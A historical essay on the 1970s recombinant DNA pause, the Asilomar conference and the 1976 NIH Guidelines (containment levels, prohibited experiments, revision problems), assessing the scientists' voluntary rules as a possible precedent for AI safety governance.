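# The NIH recombinant DNA guidelines, their international spread without a treaty, and their value as a precedent for AI safety

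## The pause on gene splicing and the Asilomar conference

Recombinant DNA is DNA that researchers make by joining pieces from different sources and copying the result in a living cell. Biologists in California first did this in 1973. A year later, a group of leading American molecular biologists asked colleagues worldwide to pause certain experiments with it because nobody knew whether the products might cause disease. In February 1975, about 150 people met at the Asilomar conference centre on the Californian coast to settle the terms on which the work could resume. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main federal funder of American biomedical research, built on those terms in its NIH Guidelines of June 1976. Within a few years, some 27 countries had similar rules without a treaty, and most of the restrictions were then lifted. *The Asilomar Conference* (Grace, 2015), a study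 for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research group in Berkeley, examines the episode as a possible guide to reducing risks from artificial intelligence (AI).

### How gene splicing works

DNA is a double chain of four chemical units, A, C, G and T, whose order carries an organism's genetic information. A on one strand pairs with T on the other, and C with G. Bacteria make proteins called restriction enzymes, which cut the chain wherever a particular short sequence occurs. The most important one for this history, EcoRI, came in 1972 from Herbert Boyer's laboratory at the University of California, San Francisco. It cuts the two strands a few units apart at the sequence GAATTC, so each new end has a single-stranded tail reading AATT. That tail will pair with any other AATT tail, whatever organism the DNA came from, so biologists call such ends "sticky". Yi (2025), in *Asilomar,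 Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate*, credits Janet Mertz, a graduate student at Stanford University, and her colleague Ronald Davis with showing that a second enzyme, DNA ligase, could easily seal together two unrelated pieces of DNA once EcoRI had cut them. Earlier methods had used the full resources of a strong biochemistry department.

A bacterium will not normally copy a loose fragment of DNA. The fragment needs a vector, a carrier that the cell does copy. The usual vectors were plasmids, small rings of DNA that bacteria keep apart from their main chromosome, and phages, the viruses that infect bacteria. To use a plasmid, a researcher opens the ring with EcoRI, mixes in the foreign fragment, seals the ring with ligase and adds it to bacteria treated with calcium, which helps them take up DNA. Only a few bacteria take up the plasmid. If it also carries a gene for resistance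 to an antibiotic, the researcher can add that antibiotic to the culture, and only the bacteria with the plasmid survive. Each survivor multiplies into a clone, a colony of identical cells that all contain the same plasmid and any foreign fragment it carries.

Boyer and Stanley Cohen, a Stanford geneticist, did this with bacterial DNA in March 1973. By October, they and Mertz's fellow student John Morrow had put frog DNA into bacteria. The bacteria copied it and transcribed it into RNA, the step before making a protein.

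### The tumour-virus experiment

Nearly all of this work used *E. coli*, a bacterium whose strains commonly live in the human gut and swap genes with other bacteria, some of them dangerous. Laboratories kept a domesticated strain, K-12, which came from a Stanford hospital patient in the 1920s, and in 1974 biologists disagreed about how well it could still survive in people. The fear was that a laboratory worker would swallow or inhale bacteria carrying a foreign gene. The bacteria might then settle in the gut, or pass their plasmid to hardier bacteria there, and the gene would spread from person to person. A gene for a toxin could turn a harmless microbe into a harmful one, and a gene for antibiotic resistance could make an infection hard to treat. Genes from a tumour virus might raise cancer rates. Many molecular biologists had come from chemistry or physics and had only basic training in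 handling germs.

The first dispute concerned an experiment that nobody carried out. Paul Berg, a Stanford biochemist, worked on SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters. Many people had already been exposed to it through contaminated batches of early polio vaccine, with no sign of a rise in cancer. Berg wanted to use SV40 to carry bacterial genes into animal cells, while Janet Mertz, who worked in his laboratory, planned to copy SV40's genes in *E. coli*. In June 1971, she described her plan at a course at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory in New York. Her instructor, Robert Pollack, telephoned Berg to object to putting a tumour virus's genes into a bacterium that lives in the human gut.

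Berg at first saw no real danger, but he consulted colleagues and shelved that part of the work before the end of winter. His group still joined SV40 DNA to a plasmid in a test tube in October 1971, making the first recombinant molecule from two unrelated species, but did not put it into any living cell. Mertz built the same hybrid far more efficiently with EcoRI in 1972 and then destroyed it in a steriliser.

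Berg also organized a first, smaller meeting at Asilomar in January 1973, on the hazards of tumour viruses. About 100 scientists attended, nearly all of them American, and they found no evidence that any known virus had caused cancer in people. Donald Fredrickson reports in *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (1991) that the published proceedings contain nothing about recombinant DNA. He had a stake in the story, because he directed the NIH from 1975 to 1981 and issued its guidelines, but he reconstructed these events from archives, tape recordings and interviews.

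### Two letters

The wider alarm began in June 1973, when Boyer described the EcoRI technique at the Gordon Research Conference on Nucleic Acids, a yearly meeting of specialists in New Hampshire. Someone in the audience called out, "Now we can combine any DNA." Two researchers from Cambridge, England, then asked the meeting's chairs, Maxine Singer of the NIH and Dieter Söll of Yale University, to make time to discuss the hazards. On the last morning, after about half an hour of discussion, those still present voted to write to the National Academy of Sciences, the private body that advises the American government on science, and to publish the letter.

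Singer and Söll (1973) warned in their draft letter of new viruses "with biological activity of unpredictable nature" and of danger to laboratory workers and the public. They suggested a study committee that could recommend "specific actions or guidelines". The letter appeared in *Science* that September.

The Academy asked Berg to lead the committee. By then other laboratories were writing to ask for plasmids, and according to Time's *Doomsday*, some of the requests came from scientists who planned the very kind of tumour-virus experiment that Berg had given up. He gathered six colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) on 17 April 1974. They included David Baltimore, a virologist there, and James Watson, who with Francis Crick had worked out the structure of DNA. Cohen, Boyer and two others from Stanford later added their names, which brought the signatures to eleven.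 The outcome, usually known as the Berg letter, came out in *Science* on 26 July 1974. In it Berg, Baltimore and colleagues (1974), in *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, made four requests:

1. Scientists throughout the world should voluntarily defer two classes of experiment until researchers had better evaluated the hazards or found ways to stop the molecules from spreading. Type 1 experiments would give bacteria a resistance to antibiotics, or an ability to make toxins, that their strain did not already have, or would combine resistances in ways unknown in nature. Type 2 experiments would link DNA from tumour viruses or other animal viruses to plasmids or to other viral DNA that can copy itself.
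2. Researchers should weigh carefully any plan to join animal DNA to a plasmid or phage, because many animal cells contain sequences that also occur in tumour viruses.
3. The director of the NIH should consider setting up an advisory committee to oversee research on the hazards, develop ways of limiting the spread of the molecules and write guidelines.
4. Scientists from all over the world should meet early in 1975 to review progress and discuss what to do about the hazards.

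The signers conceded that their concern rested on "potential rather than demonstrated risk" and that the delay would mean forgoing some worthwhile science. They had no power to enforce the pause. Roy Curtiss, a bacterial geneticist at the University of Alabama, replied with a 16-page memorandum promising to stop Type 1 experiments he already had under way. In France, the state research agency held back grants along the same lines. The National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* describes the pause as the first of its kind in the history of science and as universally observed. It lasted seven months and did not cover the whole field. The signers asked for care in experiments such as Morrow's with frog DNA but did not ask scientists to stop them.

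### Four days at Asilomar

The conference ran from 24 to 27 February 1975. Berg chaired the organizing committee, whose other active members were Baltimore, Singer, the microbiologist Richard Roblin and the Cambridge molecular biologist Sydney Brenner. Berg had sought out Europeans. *Asilomar Across the Atlantic* (Cassata and de Chadarevian, 2025) quotes a letter in which he argued that a conference with international impact needed non-Americans to help organize it and, above all, to help produce its recommendations.

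*Report of the Organizing Committee of the Asilomar Conference*, by Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, lists 155 participants: 83 from American institutions, 51 from institutions abroad and 21 from the press. Five came from the Soviet Union. The committee invited people for their expertise or because they were doing or planning recombinant DNA research, and it did not seek official delegates from governments or agencies. The Academy sponsored the meeting with money from the National Cancer Institute (part of the NIH) and the National Science Foundation (another federal funder). Western European governments added about $6,000 for the travel of members of the European Molecular Biology Organization (EMBO), a private association of elected scientists.

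The organizers confined the agenda to the danger that an engineered organism might infect people or damage the environment. They excluded military uses and the genetic engineering of human beings. According to the South Seattle Emerald's *Scientists Came Together to Set Biosafety Standards at Asilomar* (2025), they expected talk of weapons to provoke an alarmist reaction, and the reason they gave for excluding military uses was that the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 already covered them.

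Technical talks and reports from three working groups took up most of the first three days. The groups covered plasmids and phages, animal viruses, and DNA from higher organisms, and they disagreed about how much danger there was. The plasmid group proposed a long and strict classification of experiments. Watson, who had signed the Berg letter, called for an end to the pause without such restrictions. All but one member of the virus group thought existing precautions for tumour viruses would be enough for most experiments. The exception, Andrew Lewis of the NIH, wanted experiments with animal viruses to wait until safer vectors were available.

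On the Tuesday afternoon, Brenner pressed an idea that eased the deadlock. Researchers could cripple the bacteria and vectors so that they would die outside the laboratory, as well as containing them with equipment and careful practice. Several phage specialists stayed up that night and had a design for a safer vector on paper by morning.

On Wednesday, the last evening, the lawyers spoke. Daniel Singer, Maxine Singer's husband, told the scientists that the public paid for their research and would have to have a say in it. Alexander Capron of the University of Pennsylvania said that some regulation was necessary and that government would insist on taking part. The National Academy of Sciences' printed programme, *International Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (1975), also listed him to discuss how nations might coordinate their policies. Roger Dworkin of Indiana University then described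 the possible legal consequences if somebody fell ill: negligence suits, claims under strict liability (where the injured person need not prove fault) and workers' compensation. He mentioned that the secretary of labor might even have the final word on the rules, under workplace safety law. Fredrickson judged that the evening made the scientists more determined to unite and finish the work themselves.

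The organizing committee spent the night writing a provisional statement, and participants had copies at half past eight on Thursday morning. Berg hoped for informal agreement, but Brenner forced a vote on one sentence: "Work should proceed, but with appropriate safeguards; the pause is over." Nearly everyone voted for it. They argued over the details until the lunch bell, when Berg put the whole amended statement to a show of hands. Cohen protested that he could not support a text whose wording he had not seen. Four or five people voted against it, including Cohen, Watson and the Stanford geneticist Joshua Lederberg. Ephraim Anderson, a British specialist in gut infections, thought that most of those present knew too little about dangerous microbes. He said years later that he voted yes because he had not had time to consider all the issues.

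### What the summary statement recommended

The organizers revised the conference statement after the meeting, and the National Academy of Sciences approved it on 20 May 1975. *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1975) set out two principles: containment should be an essential part of experimental design, and its strength should match the estimated risk as closely as possible. Because the risk estimates were guesswork, precautions should be stricter at the start and change as knowledge grew.

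They sorted experiments into four grades: minimal, low, moderate and high risk. Joining DNA from bacteria that already exchange genes in nature required little more than the precautions of a hospital laboratory. Experiments with DNA from frogs and other cold-blooded animals were graded low risk and required the safest available host and vector. DNA from mammals and birds was more likely to carry viruses that could infect people, so they asked for moderate-risk facilities and a host and vector that had been shown to grow poorly outside the laboratory. They applied the same conditions to most work with animal viruses. As a result, many Type 2 experiments were now allowed in principle but had to wait for weakened bacteria and vectors that were still being developed.

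Researchers were still barred from cloning DNA from highly dangerous microbes or DNA containing toxin genes, and from growing more than ten litres of any recombinant culture able to make a harmful product. The head of each laboratory had to warn and train the staff. The provisional statement had a section on checking whether laboratories complied, but the organizers left it out of the final text because the participants had never discussed it and it suited mainly American institutions. They attached a model scheme to their report instead.

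### Guideline, regulation and treaty

The summary statement was not binding. It urged individual scientists to follow its recommendations until national bodies had written their own codes. The force of such a code depends on who issues it and how.

On 28 February, the day after the vote, a new NIH advisory committee held its first meeting and adopted the provisional statement as interim rules for federally supported laboratories. These guidelines were not law, but the NIH could enforce them because it funded the great majority of American recombinant DNA projects and could withdraw the money from a laboratory that broke its rules. A company that took no federal grants could legally ignore them.

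A regulation has the force of national law. It applies to everyone it covers, whoever pays for the work, and the state can punish violations. Dworkin had regulation in mind when he brought up workplace safety, and Lederberg feared it when he warned the conference that the plasmid group's proposals might end up "crystallizing into legislation".

A treaty is an agreement that binds states under international law, and it usually affects laboratories only through the laws each state then passes. One such treaty, the Biological Weapons Convention, came into force on 26 March 1975, a month after Asilomar. *Two golden anniversaries in the biological sciences* (Imperiale and Casadevall, 2025) contrasts the convention, as the work of nation states, with a conference that individual scientists organized. The Asilomar organizers proposed no treaty for recombinant DNA and wrote only that they hoped countries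 would match containment to risk in a consistent way, through "formal and informal channels of information".

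## What the 1976 NIH Guidelines required

The Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee (RAC) adopted the Asilomar statement as interim rules. The RAC was formed in October 1974, three months after the Berg letter asked for such a committee. Its members were mostly molecular biologists and geneticists, including Roy Curtiss and David Hogness, a Stanford biochemist who had signed the letter. They had to turn Asilomar's four broad grades of risk into rules detailed enough for a laboratory to look up what kind of room and bacterium an experiment needed. The resulting NIH Guidelines were stricter than the Asilomar statement.

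### Three drafts and a public hearing

In May 1975 the RAC asked a subcommittee under Hogness to write a first draft, and in July it met at Woods Hole, Massachusetts, to turn the draft into proposed guidelines. Most of the critics who wrote letters in response thought the Woods Hole version too lax, while others thought it too strict, according to NIH's *Recombinant DNA Research Guidelines* (1976), which contains both the rules and Fredrickson's reasons for them. Forty-eight biologists signed a petition against the Woods Hole version. The RAC assigned the revision to a second subcommittee, under Elizabeth Kutter of Evergreen State College.

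The committee met at La Jolla, California, on 4 and 5 December, with the Hogness, Woods Hole and Kutter versions set out side by side, line by line. Members voted on each item and often added new wording. In the introduction to the Guidelines, they conceded that the hazards could be "guessed at, speculated about, or voted upon", but that nobody could know them for certain without experimental data, most of which did not exist.

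The chairman, DeWitt Stetten of the NIH, telephoned Fredrickson, the agency's director, to tell him that the country had its rules. In *A History of the Recombinant DNA Guidelines in the United States*, Fredrickson writes that he later heard Stetten had returned to the room with drooping shoulders and mumbled, "He wants to have a public hearing on them." The law did not require a hearing, since an NIH director could set conditions for the researchers he funded without consulting the public, and many people resented the decision to hold one. Fredrickson had run the agency for only a few months and, by his own account, had "barely heard of restriction enzymes" that autumn. He wanted the argument to take place in public because he expected critics to attack whatever he decided, perhaps in court.

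The hearing took place at the NIH in Bethesda, Maryland, on 9 and 10 February 1976, before the director's general advisory committee, to which Fredrickson had added consultants in law, ethics, consumer affairs and the environment. Some speakers thought the draft exaggerated the danger and would hold research back needlessly. Others thought it leaned towards promoting research, and that scientists should have to prove the danger minimal. Fredrickson best remembered the advice of a judge, David Bazelon, to let everything come out, "warts and all", because rules that the public did not accept would be worthless.

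In April Fredrickson sent the disputed points back to the RAC. He later recalled that the changes after the hearing mainly added administrative structure, but his June 1976 decision also records substantive ones. The draft would have let researchers release an engineered organism outdoors once controlled tests had left no reasonable doubt of its safety, but Fredrickson banned release altogether. The RAC raised the precautions for DNA from bacteria that do not exchange genes with *E. coli* and from cold-blooded vertebrates that make a potent toxin. It also voted eight to four for lighter precautions for DNA from the embryos of cold-blooded vertebrates, which Fredrickson accepted.

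NIH Director Donald Fredrickson issued the Guidelines on 23 June 1976. Federal law called for a study of the environmental effects before such a step, but he went ahead without one because he thought scientists were starting to feel less bound by what they had agreed at Asilomar, and because some towns were threatening to write their own rules. A draft of the study came out in September.

### The prohibited experiments

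Maxine Singer, one of the Asilomar organizers, wrote a guide to the rules for working scientists. Singer (1977), in *A Summary of the National Institutes of Health (USA) Guidelines*, lists six kinds of experiment that laboratories were not to do for the time being, because the damage could be too great if containment failed:

- **Cloning DNA from dangerous microbes.** The federal Center for Disease Control sorted microbes into five classes. DNA from class 2, which included salmonella and the measles virus, was acceptable. DNA from class 3 upwards, which took in the smallpox, yellow fever and Lassa viruses, was not. The ban extended to tumour viruses of moderate risk and to cells known to carry any of these agents.
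- **Cloning genes for very potent toxins**, such as botulinum toxin, diphtheria toxin and snake venom.
- **Making a plant disease worse**, by increasing its virulence or the range of plants it could attack.
- **Releasing any organism with recombinant DNA** into the environment.
- **Giving a microbe resistance to a drug** if it was not known to acquire that resistance naturally and if the result could spoil the drug's use in medicine or farming. *E. coli* itself fell outside this ban, because it already acquires resistance to every antibiotic known to act against it.
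- **Growing more than ten litres** of a culture whose recombinant DNA was known to make a harmful product. The RAC could grant exceptions for work of direct benefit to society.

The Asilomar statement had ruled out only the dangerous microbes, the toxins and the large cultures.

### Four kinds of room

The Guidelines assigned every permitted experiment both a level of physical containment, from P1 to P4, and a level of biological containment, from EK1 to EK3, so that each would serve as a backup in case the other failed.

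P1 was an ordinary laboratory. Staff worked on open benches with standard microbiological technique, and the public could walk in. P2 required an autoclave (a steam steriliser) in the building and limits on access during experiments. Any step likely to produce a lot of aerosol (fine airborne droplets that a worker might breathe in) had to take place in a safety cabinet, a ventilated enclosure that draws air away from the worker and filters it. NIH estimated that such a cabinet could reduce exposure by up to a factor of 10,000. Most laboratories could meet P1 and P2 at little extra cost.

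The P3 requirements were harder to meet. The laboratory had to be separated from public areas by an air lock or a controlled corridor, and its ventilation had to draw air inwards. All work with open vessels had to be done in cabinets, which cost about $5,000 each, and NIH assumed one for every three workers. Refitting the ventilation of an older building would cost around $200 per square foot, and NIH accepted that this might keep some institutions out of P3 research.

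A P4 facility, a type designed for microbes that cause serious epidemics, was a separate building or a completely isolated part of one. Staff entered and left through changing rooms and showers. They handled cultures through gloves fixed to gas-tight cabinets and had to sterilise all waste before it left the facility. Two equipped rooms of 10 by 20 feet would cost about $750,000. Fewer than 30 facilities in the United States had the potential to qualify.

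### Three kinds of weakened bacterium

Biological containment put into practice the idea that Brenner had pressed at Asilomar. The letters EK refer to *E. coli* K-12.

EK1 meant the K-12 that laboratories already used, with either a plasmid that could not transfer itself to other cells or a suitable phage. The RAC thought this moderately safe, Singer explains, partly because K-12 does not usually settle in a healthy bowel or multiply much there. It does survive passage through the gut, so it might transfer its plasmid to the bacteria living there, but only if it first picked up a second plasmid that supplied the means of transfer, which was rare. The RAC concluded that a laboratory accident involving a few hundred or a few thousand bacteria was unlikely to spread the DNA. It still recommended that people taking antibiotics, or with certain digestive disorders, stay away from the work until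 they had recovered, because K-12 might fare better in them.

For EK2, researchers had to alter the host, the vector or both, and then show in the laboratory that a genetic marker on the vector (a gene whose presence is easy to detect) would survive in natural conditions with a frequency no greater than 10⁻⁸, or one in 100 million. The test counted the marker, and not only living K-12 cells, so DNA that had moved into another bacterium also counted as surviving. To pass, a researcher might breed a host that needed unusual nutrients or died on contact with bile salts, or a plasmid that stopped working at body temperature.

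An EK3 system was an EK2 system that had also passed tests in animals, including humans or other primates, and in other relevant environments. The RAC chose not to specify those tests because no one was close to having a candidate system.

The RAC had to review the data for each proposed EK2 or EK3 system, and the NIH director had to certify the system. The committee approved its first EK2 system in April 1976. By January 1977 the only certified systems used one weakened bacterium, χ1776, with a choice of two plasmids, or one modified phage. No EK3 system existed, so any experiment that needed one was in effect still under a moratorium. Fredrickson also worried that bacteria weak enough for EK2 might barely grow even in the laboratory.

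How much safety did these barriers buy? NIH tried a calculation for an imaginary low-risk experiment. It supposed that a given bacterium had a chance of 1 in 100 of escaping, then 1 in 10,000 of surviving outside, then 1 in a million of establishing itself somewhere it could multiply:

10⁻² × 10⁻⁴ × 10⁻⁶ = 10⁻¹²

That is one in a trillion, even if every later step towards harm were certain to follow. NIH added that this figure had to be compared with the number of bacteria in the experiment. A litre of dense culture can hold about a trillion, so much of the safety depended on the later steps being unlikely, such as the bacterium reaching another organism in sufficient numbers and making enough of a harmful protein. NIH had no data to estimate how likely those steps were.

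### DNA from closer relatives

The level of containment depended mainly on where the foreign DNA came from. Among animals and plants, DNA from sources more closely related to humans needed stricter containment, and Fredrickson's decision gives two reasons. The first was that a bacterium able to express a gene from a close relative of ours might make a hormone or enzyme that also acts in the human body. A bacterium that made insulin, for instance, would be valuable under containment and possibly dangerous if it could live in the wild. The second reason, which he considered more concrete and which had already been given at Asilomar, was that a virus able to infect people might be copied along with the DNA. Embryos are less likely to carry viruses than adults, so the rules for embryonic DNA from primates and cold-blooded vertebrates were less strict.

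The worry about hormones was still largely conjecture, because in 1976 biologists had not shown that *E. coli* could accurately make proteins from the genes of higher organisms. The first hint that it could use such genes at all had come when a fragment of yeast DNA restored a defective *E. coli* strain's ability to make histidine, one of the building blocks of protein.

For DNA from other bacteria, the RAC instead considered whether the donor already exchanged genes with *E. coli* in nature. If it did, the new combination had probably arisen many times before, so DNA from a harmless donor required only P1 and EK1 containment. DNA from harmless bacteria that did not exchange genes with *E. coli* required more containment than DNA from most plants, even though plants are much more closely related to humans.

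The table gives the levels for shotgun experiments in *E. coli* K-12. In these experiments, the researcher cuts up all of an organism's DNA and puts the whole mixture of fragments into bacteria without knowing what each fragment contains.

| Source of the DNA | Levels required | Exceptions |
|---|---|---|
| Primates | P3 + EK3, or P4 + EK2 | Embryos: P3 + EK2 |
| Other mammals | P3 + EK2 | |
| Birds | P3 + EK2 | |
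| Cold-blooded vertebrates | P2 + EK2 | Embryos: P2 + EK1; toxin producers: P3 + EK2 |
| Insects, other lower animals, fungi | P2 + EK1 | Toxin producers and carriers of disease: P3 + EK2 |
| Plants | P2 + EK1 | Dangerous products or disease: P3 + EK2 |
| Harmless bacteria that exchange genes with *E. coli* | P1 + EK1 | |
| Harmless bacteria that do not | P2 + EK2, or P3 + EK1 | |

### Reading off the levels

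The 1976 guidelines allowed a laboratory to make a shotgun collection of DNA from an adult monkey, provided the tissue carried no forbidden virus. They required either P3 with EK3 or P4 with EK2. No EK3 system existed, so the laboratory had to use a certified EK2 strain in one of the few P4 facilities. For DNA from a monkey embryo with no adult tissue mixed in, P3 with EK2 was enough.

A laboratory working with chicken DNA started at P3 and EK2, but it could lower the requirement by learning more about the DNA it was inserting. If it first purified the fragment it wanted to at least 99 per cent of the DNA by weight and had evidence that no harmful genes were present, it could move down one step on one of the two scales, to P2 with EK2 or P3 with EK1. Alternatively, it could carry out the shotgun experiment at P3 and EK2, pick out the clone it wanted, study it rigorously and ask NIH for permission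 to continue at P2 and EK1.

Experiments with plant DNA required only P2 and EK1, so a laboratory with an autoclave in the building and an ordinary K-12 strain could usually begin once it had approval. If the plant carried a disease agent or made a dangerous product, the experiment required P3 and EK2.

The guidelines allowed both of the experiments that had started the controversy in 1971, subject to conditions. They classed SV40 as a low-risk tumour virus, so it was not on the prohibited list. Janet Mertz's plan to copy its genes in *E. coli* would have required P4 and EK2 containment, or P3 and EK3, as for any animal virus. Berg's plan to use SV40 to carry bacterial genes into animal cells could have gone ahead in a P3 laboratory if he used a defective form of the virus and a purified bacterial fragment with no toxin genes. He would also have had to show that the combination grew no better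 in human cells than SV40 itself.

The RAC also set stricter rules for SV40 than the Asilomar conference had. Under the wording of the conference statement, a researcher could have put the part of SV40's DNA that does not cause tumours into an *E. coli* plasmid with minimal containment. The Guidelines required P3 or P4 containment for the same experiment.

### Who had to comply, and who gave permission

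The Guidelines bound the NIH's own laboratories and everyone who held an NIH grant or contract. On the day of their release, NIH (1976) announced that it would send them to all of its roughly 25,000 grantees and contractors. The penalty for breaking them was losing the funding for the grant or contract. NIH expected that without a penalty, compliance with the Asilomar statement would decline over time.

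Nobody else had to comply unless another body imposed the same terms. By January 1977, the National Science Foundation, the Department of Defense, NASA and the federal energy research agency had said they would apply the rules to research they funded. Johnson (1982) reports in *The NIH Recombinant DNA Guidelines*, a briefing for Congress, that most companies followed the rules voluntarily. Fredrickson also planned to ask journals to have authors describe the containment they had used, because he thought the expectations of fellow scientists could strongly encourage conformity.

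Permission came in stages. The principal investigator, the scientist in charge of a project, judged the hazard, proposed the containment levels, trained the staff and prepared for accidents. The university or institute had to set up a biohazards committee, later called the institutional biosafety committee. Every year the committee certified to the NIH that the facilities, procedures and training were adequate. It could also decide which containment levels an experiment needed, but did not have to. The RAC had wanted to forbid local committees from making that decision, but Fredrickson removed the ban.

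An NIH study section, the panel of scientists that judged the grant application's merit, also independently checked the containment levels. A new Office of Recombinant DNA Activities, under William Gartland, then reviewed the paperwork before NIH released any money. Disagreements could go to the RAC, and NIH's deputy director for science made the final decision. NIH staff were to inspect P4 facilities, but other laboratories only where it seemed necessary. Day-to-day compliance at most laboratories therefore depended on the investigator and colleagues at the same institution.

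Fredrickson says that American scientists preferred this central control because they did not want local committees second-guessing their experiments. The arrangement left the NIH with a great many small decisions. British officials, who were writing their own rules at about the same time, chose to start with minimum rules and add the rest case by case.

### Rules that were hard to change

Following the Asilomar principle, the RAC had initially set the containment levels high, and the Guidelines called for a review at least once a year. Fredrickson had resisted turning the Guidelines into regulations, partly because he wanted to be able to change them quickly. Yet they contained no procedure for revision and gave NIH staff no general power to interpret the rules or make minor changes. He later considered both omissions mistakes, although he had avoided the regulatory agencies' elaborate procedures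 because he feared they would slow everything down.

The need for changes became clear within six months. Fredrickson came to think that the RAC should have consulted more specialists in infectious disease, who knew how unlikely it was that K-12 could become an epidemic germ, and that the levels for viral DNA needed more thought. But without an agreed way to amend the rules, opponents of the research could contest how the NIH changed them, and each proposed change led to further hearings and legal review. The first full revision did not take effect until 2 January 1979, so the rules stayed almost unchanged for two and a half years while the science advanced. During that time, a researcher who wanted to make a significant change to an approved experiment had to apply to the NIH and wait for an answer.

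## The case that scientists' voluntary rules worked

The NIH Guidelines were slow to change, but most of the people who had shaped them later approved of them. Berg and Singer (1995), two of the Asilomar organizers, made the fullest case in *The recombinant DNA controversy*, twenty years after the conference. They wrote that researchers had carried out "literally millions of experiments" without incident, that nobody had documented a hazard to public health, and that scientists had gained in the long run from being frank and prudent. Quartz's *The Asilomar genetics conference offers hints for AI ethics* quotes Berg's 2008 statement in *Nature* that the guidelines "have proved remarkably effective".

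David Baltimore, another organizer, was less enthusiastic about the rules themselves. In *Asilomar* (2017), his slides for a talk at the NIH, he called them "overly strict" in hindsight and added that no danger had ever materialised. But "things would have been a lot worse had we not done what we did," he says in Distillations' *An Absolute Good?* (2025), a magazine article for the fiftieth anniversary. Donald Fredrickson, who had issued the Guidelines, ended his history of them with a section headed "Moral". He granted there that people might one day regard the whole affair as "a social aberration", but maintained that its beginnings were honourable, that uncertainty about a risk is "a compelling reason for caution", and that scientists should respond the same way next time. In another anniversary piece, Imperiale and Casadevall called the episode "a remarkable success story" that eventually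 led to human insulin, vaccines and pest-resistant crops.

Apart from the 2025 editorial, these views come from people judging their own work, and Berg's became more favorable over time. In March 1977, a television interviewer asked him whether he regretted raising the alarm. He said it had been right at the time, but he did not know what he would do if he had to decide again. According to Distillations, he told a senator that the exercise had become "nightmarish and disastrous". The restrictions were then at their tightest, and Congress was considering legislation.

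The defenders also see limits to this approach. Berg and Baltimore both told Grace in 2015 that Asilomar had worked because the questions were scientific, and that the same approach would not settle disputes over embryonic stem cells, where people disagree about religion and ethics. In Michigan Public's *50 years after a seminal conference, big questions about biotechnology remain* (2025), Michael Imperiale says it made sense to leave the matter to experts when very few people did this work, but that researchers should no longer decide alone.

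### From the alarm to the graded rules

The argument starts with who raised the alarm. Berg pointed out in his 2008 essay that it was scientists, not the politicians, religious groups or journalists one might have expected. They had early warning that nobody else could have had. Some of the scientists who telephoned Berg for materials described what he called "some kind of horror experiment", and when he asked about the hazards, he found that they had not thought about them. These callers were experts too, so the anecdote is also evidence against the idea that technical knowledge makes people cautious. The alarm depended on a few individuals, such as Robert Pollack and Berg himself, who asked about the hazards and had the standing to make colleagues listen.

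The scientists also paused before anyone was hurt. Berg and Singer contrasted this with environmental hazards, which governments sometimes regulate only after a material has done dramatic damage. Baltimore set aside polio experiments that would have used the new technique, and he knew of violations of the pause only in the Soviet Union.

Scientists meant the pause to last only until they had found "a safe way forward", as Baltimore puts it in Caltech Archives' *David Baltimore Oral History Interview* (2009). Some critics wanted no recombinant DNA work at all, and some scientists wanted no restrictions. Because the Asilomar scheme graded experiments by risk, most of the work could resume while the experiments that looked most dangerous stayed off limits, and NIH could move an experiment to a stricter or looser grade as evidence came in.

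Other countries then adopted similar rules, although nobody could compel them. Baltimore thought international attendance at Asilomar was essential because no body can make countries follow guidelines. Fredrickson wrote that the NIH did not think it could write rules for the whole world. The spread is good evidence that governments and research councils will sometimes copy a safety rule without a treaty. It is weaker evidence that the scientists' arguments persuaded them, because research councils could have had other reasons to follow the country with the most molecular biologists. Berg and Singer mention the foreign rules only in passing and do not explain them.

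### Guidelines that could change faster than law

Baltimore considered the gradual relaxation of the Guidelines the key to everything researchers later achieved with the technique, and said it was possible because the rules "were not law and were judged by scientists". In a 1976 remark that Grace quotes, Maxine Singer likewise said that she and her colleagues were trying to prevent legislation because it "would be inflexible". Berg and Singer later credited the scientists' openness with making officials willing to start with strict guidelines and loosen them as knowledge grew. By 1995 most recombinant DNA experiments were unregulated.

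The two authors recommended this approach for other fields, where strict regulations sometimes stay in force long after people learn that a risk is minimal. They gave an example from their own field, where government agencies still set tougher requirements for a plant with one precise, known genetic alteration than for a conventionally bred plant that probably contains unknown ones.

The bills of the late 1970s support their case. Distillations describes a California proposal to permanently adopt rules at least as strict as the NIH's. Berg wrote to its sponsor that he was "unalterably opposed" to it. Such a law could have held the state's laboratories to the 1976 containment levels regardless of what anyone learned later. Fredrickson counted 12 bills on DNA research in the 1977–78 Congress. None became law, so the United States has no federal statute to compare with the Guidelines for speed.

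The main evidence on the other side is that the Guidelines barely changed for two and a half years, even though they were not law then either. According to Fredrickson, the RAC began work on a revision in January 1977. A two-day hearing followed that December, and then a second hearing in September 1978, 170 letters from the public, and a review by government lawyers of how the rules fitted existing law. Changes came faster only after the 1979 version set out a procedure for continuous revision, which even allowed the rules to be abolished. A legislature could write a similar procedure into a statute, or let an agency amend the technical details. The advantage of guidelines is that no legislature has to vote on each change, but somebody still needs clear authority to make changes.

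### Zero accidents in n experiments

The last step in the argument is the clean safety record. Berg relied on it as early as February 1978, in an unpublished draft of a sequel to his 1974 letter. He wrote that researchers had completed more than 250 studies with "no indication of harm to humans or the environment".

How much can a run without accidents prove? Suppose that every experiment has the same small chance p of causing an accident, and that one experiment does not affect another. The chance that n experiments all pass safely is then (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest accident rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean run, set that chance at 5 per cent:

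(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

The rule gives the upper end of a 95 per cent confidence interval, and the 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended the rule for n above 30 in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, which addressed surgeons reporting operations with no complications.

The figures below are illustrative. Only the 250 comes from the history, and a single study may include many experiments.

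| Experiments without an accident | Upper bound on the accident rate | Accidents at that rate in the next million experiments |
|---|---|---|
| 250 | 12 in 1,000 | 12,000 |
| 10,000 | 3 in 10,000 | 300 |
| 1,000,000 | 3 in 1,000,000 | 3 |

Berg's count in 1978 was therefore weak evidence of safety by itself, and the millions of experiments done by 1995 were much stronger evidence. Still, even three accidents per million experiments would be too many if one of them could start a lethal epidemic.

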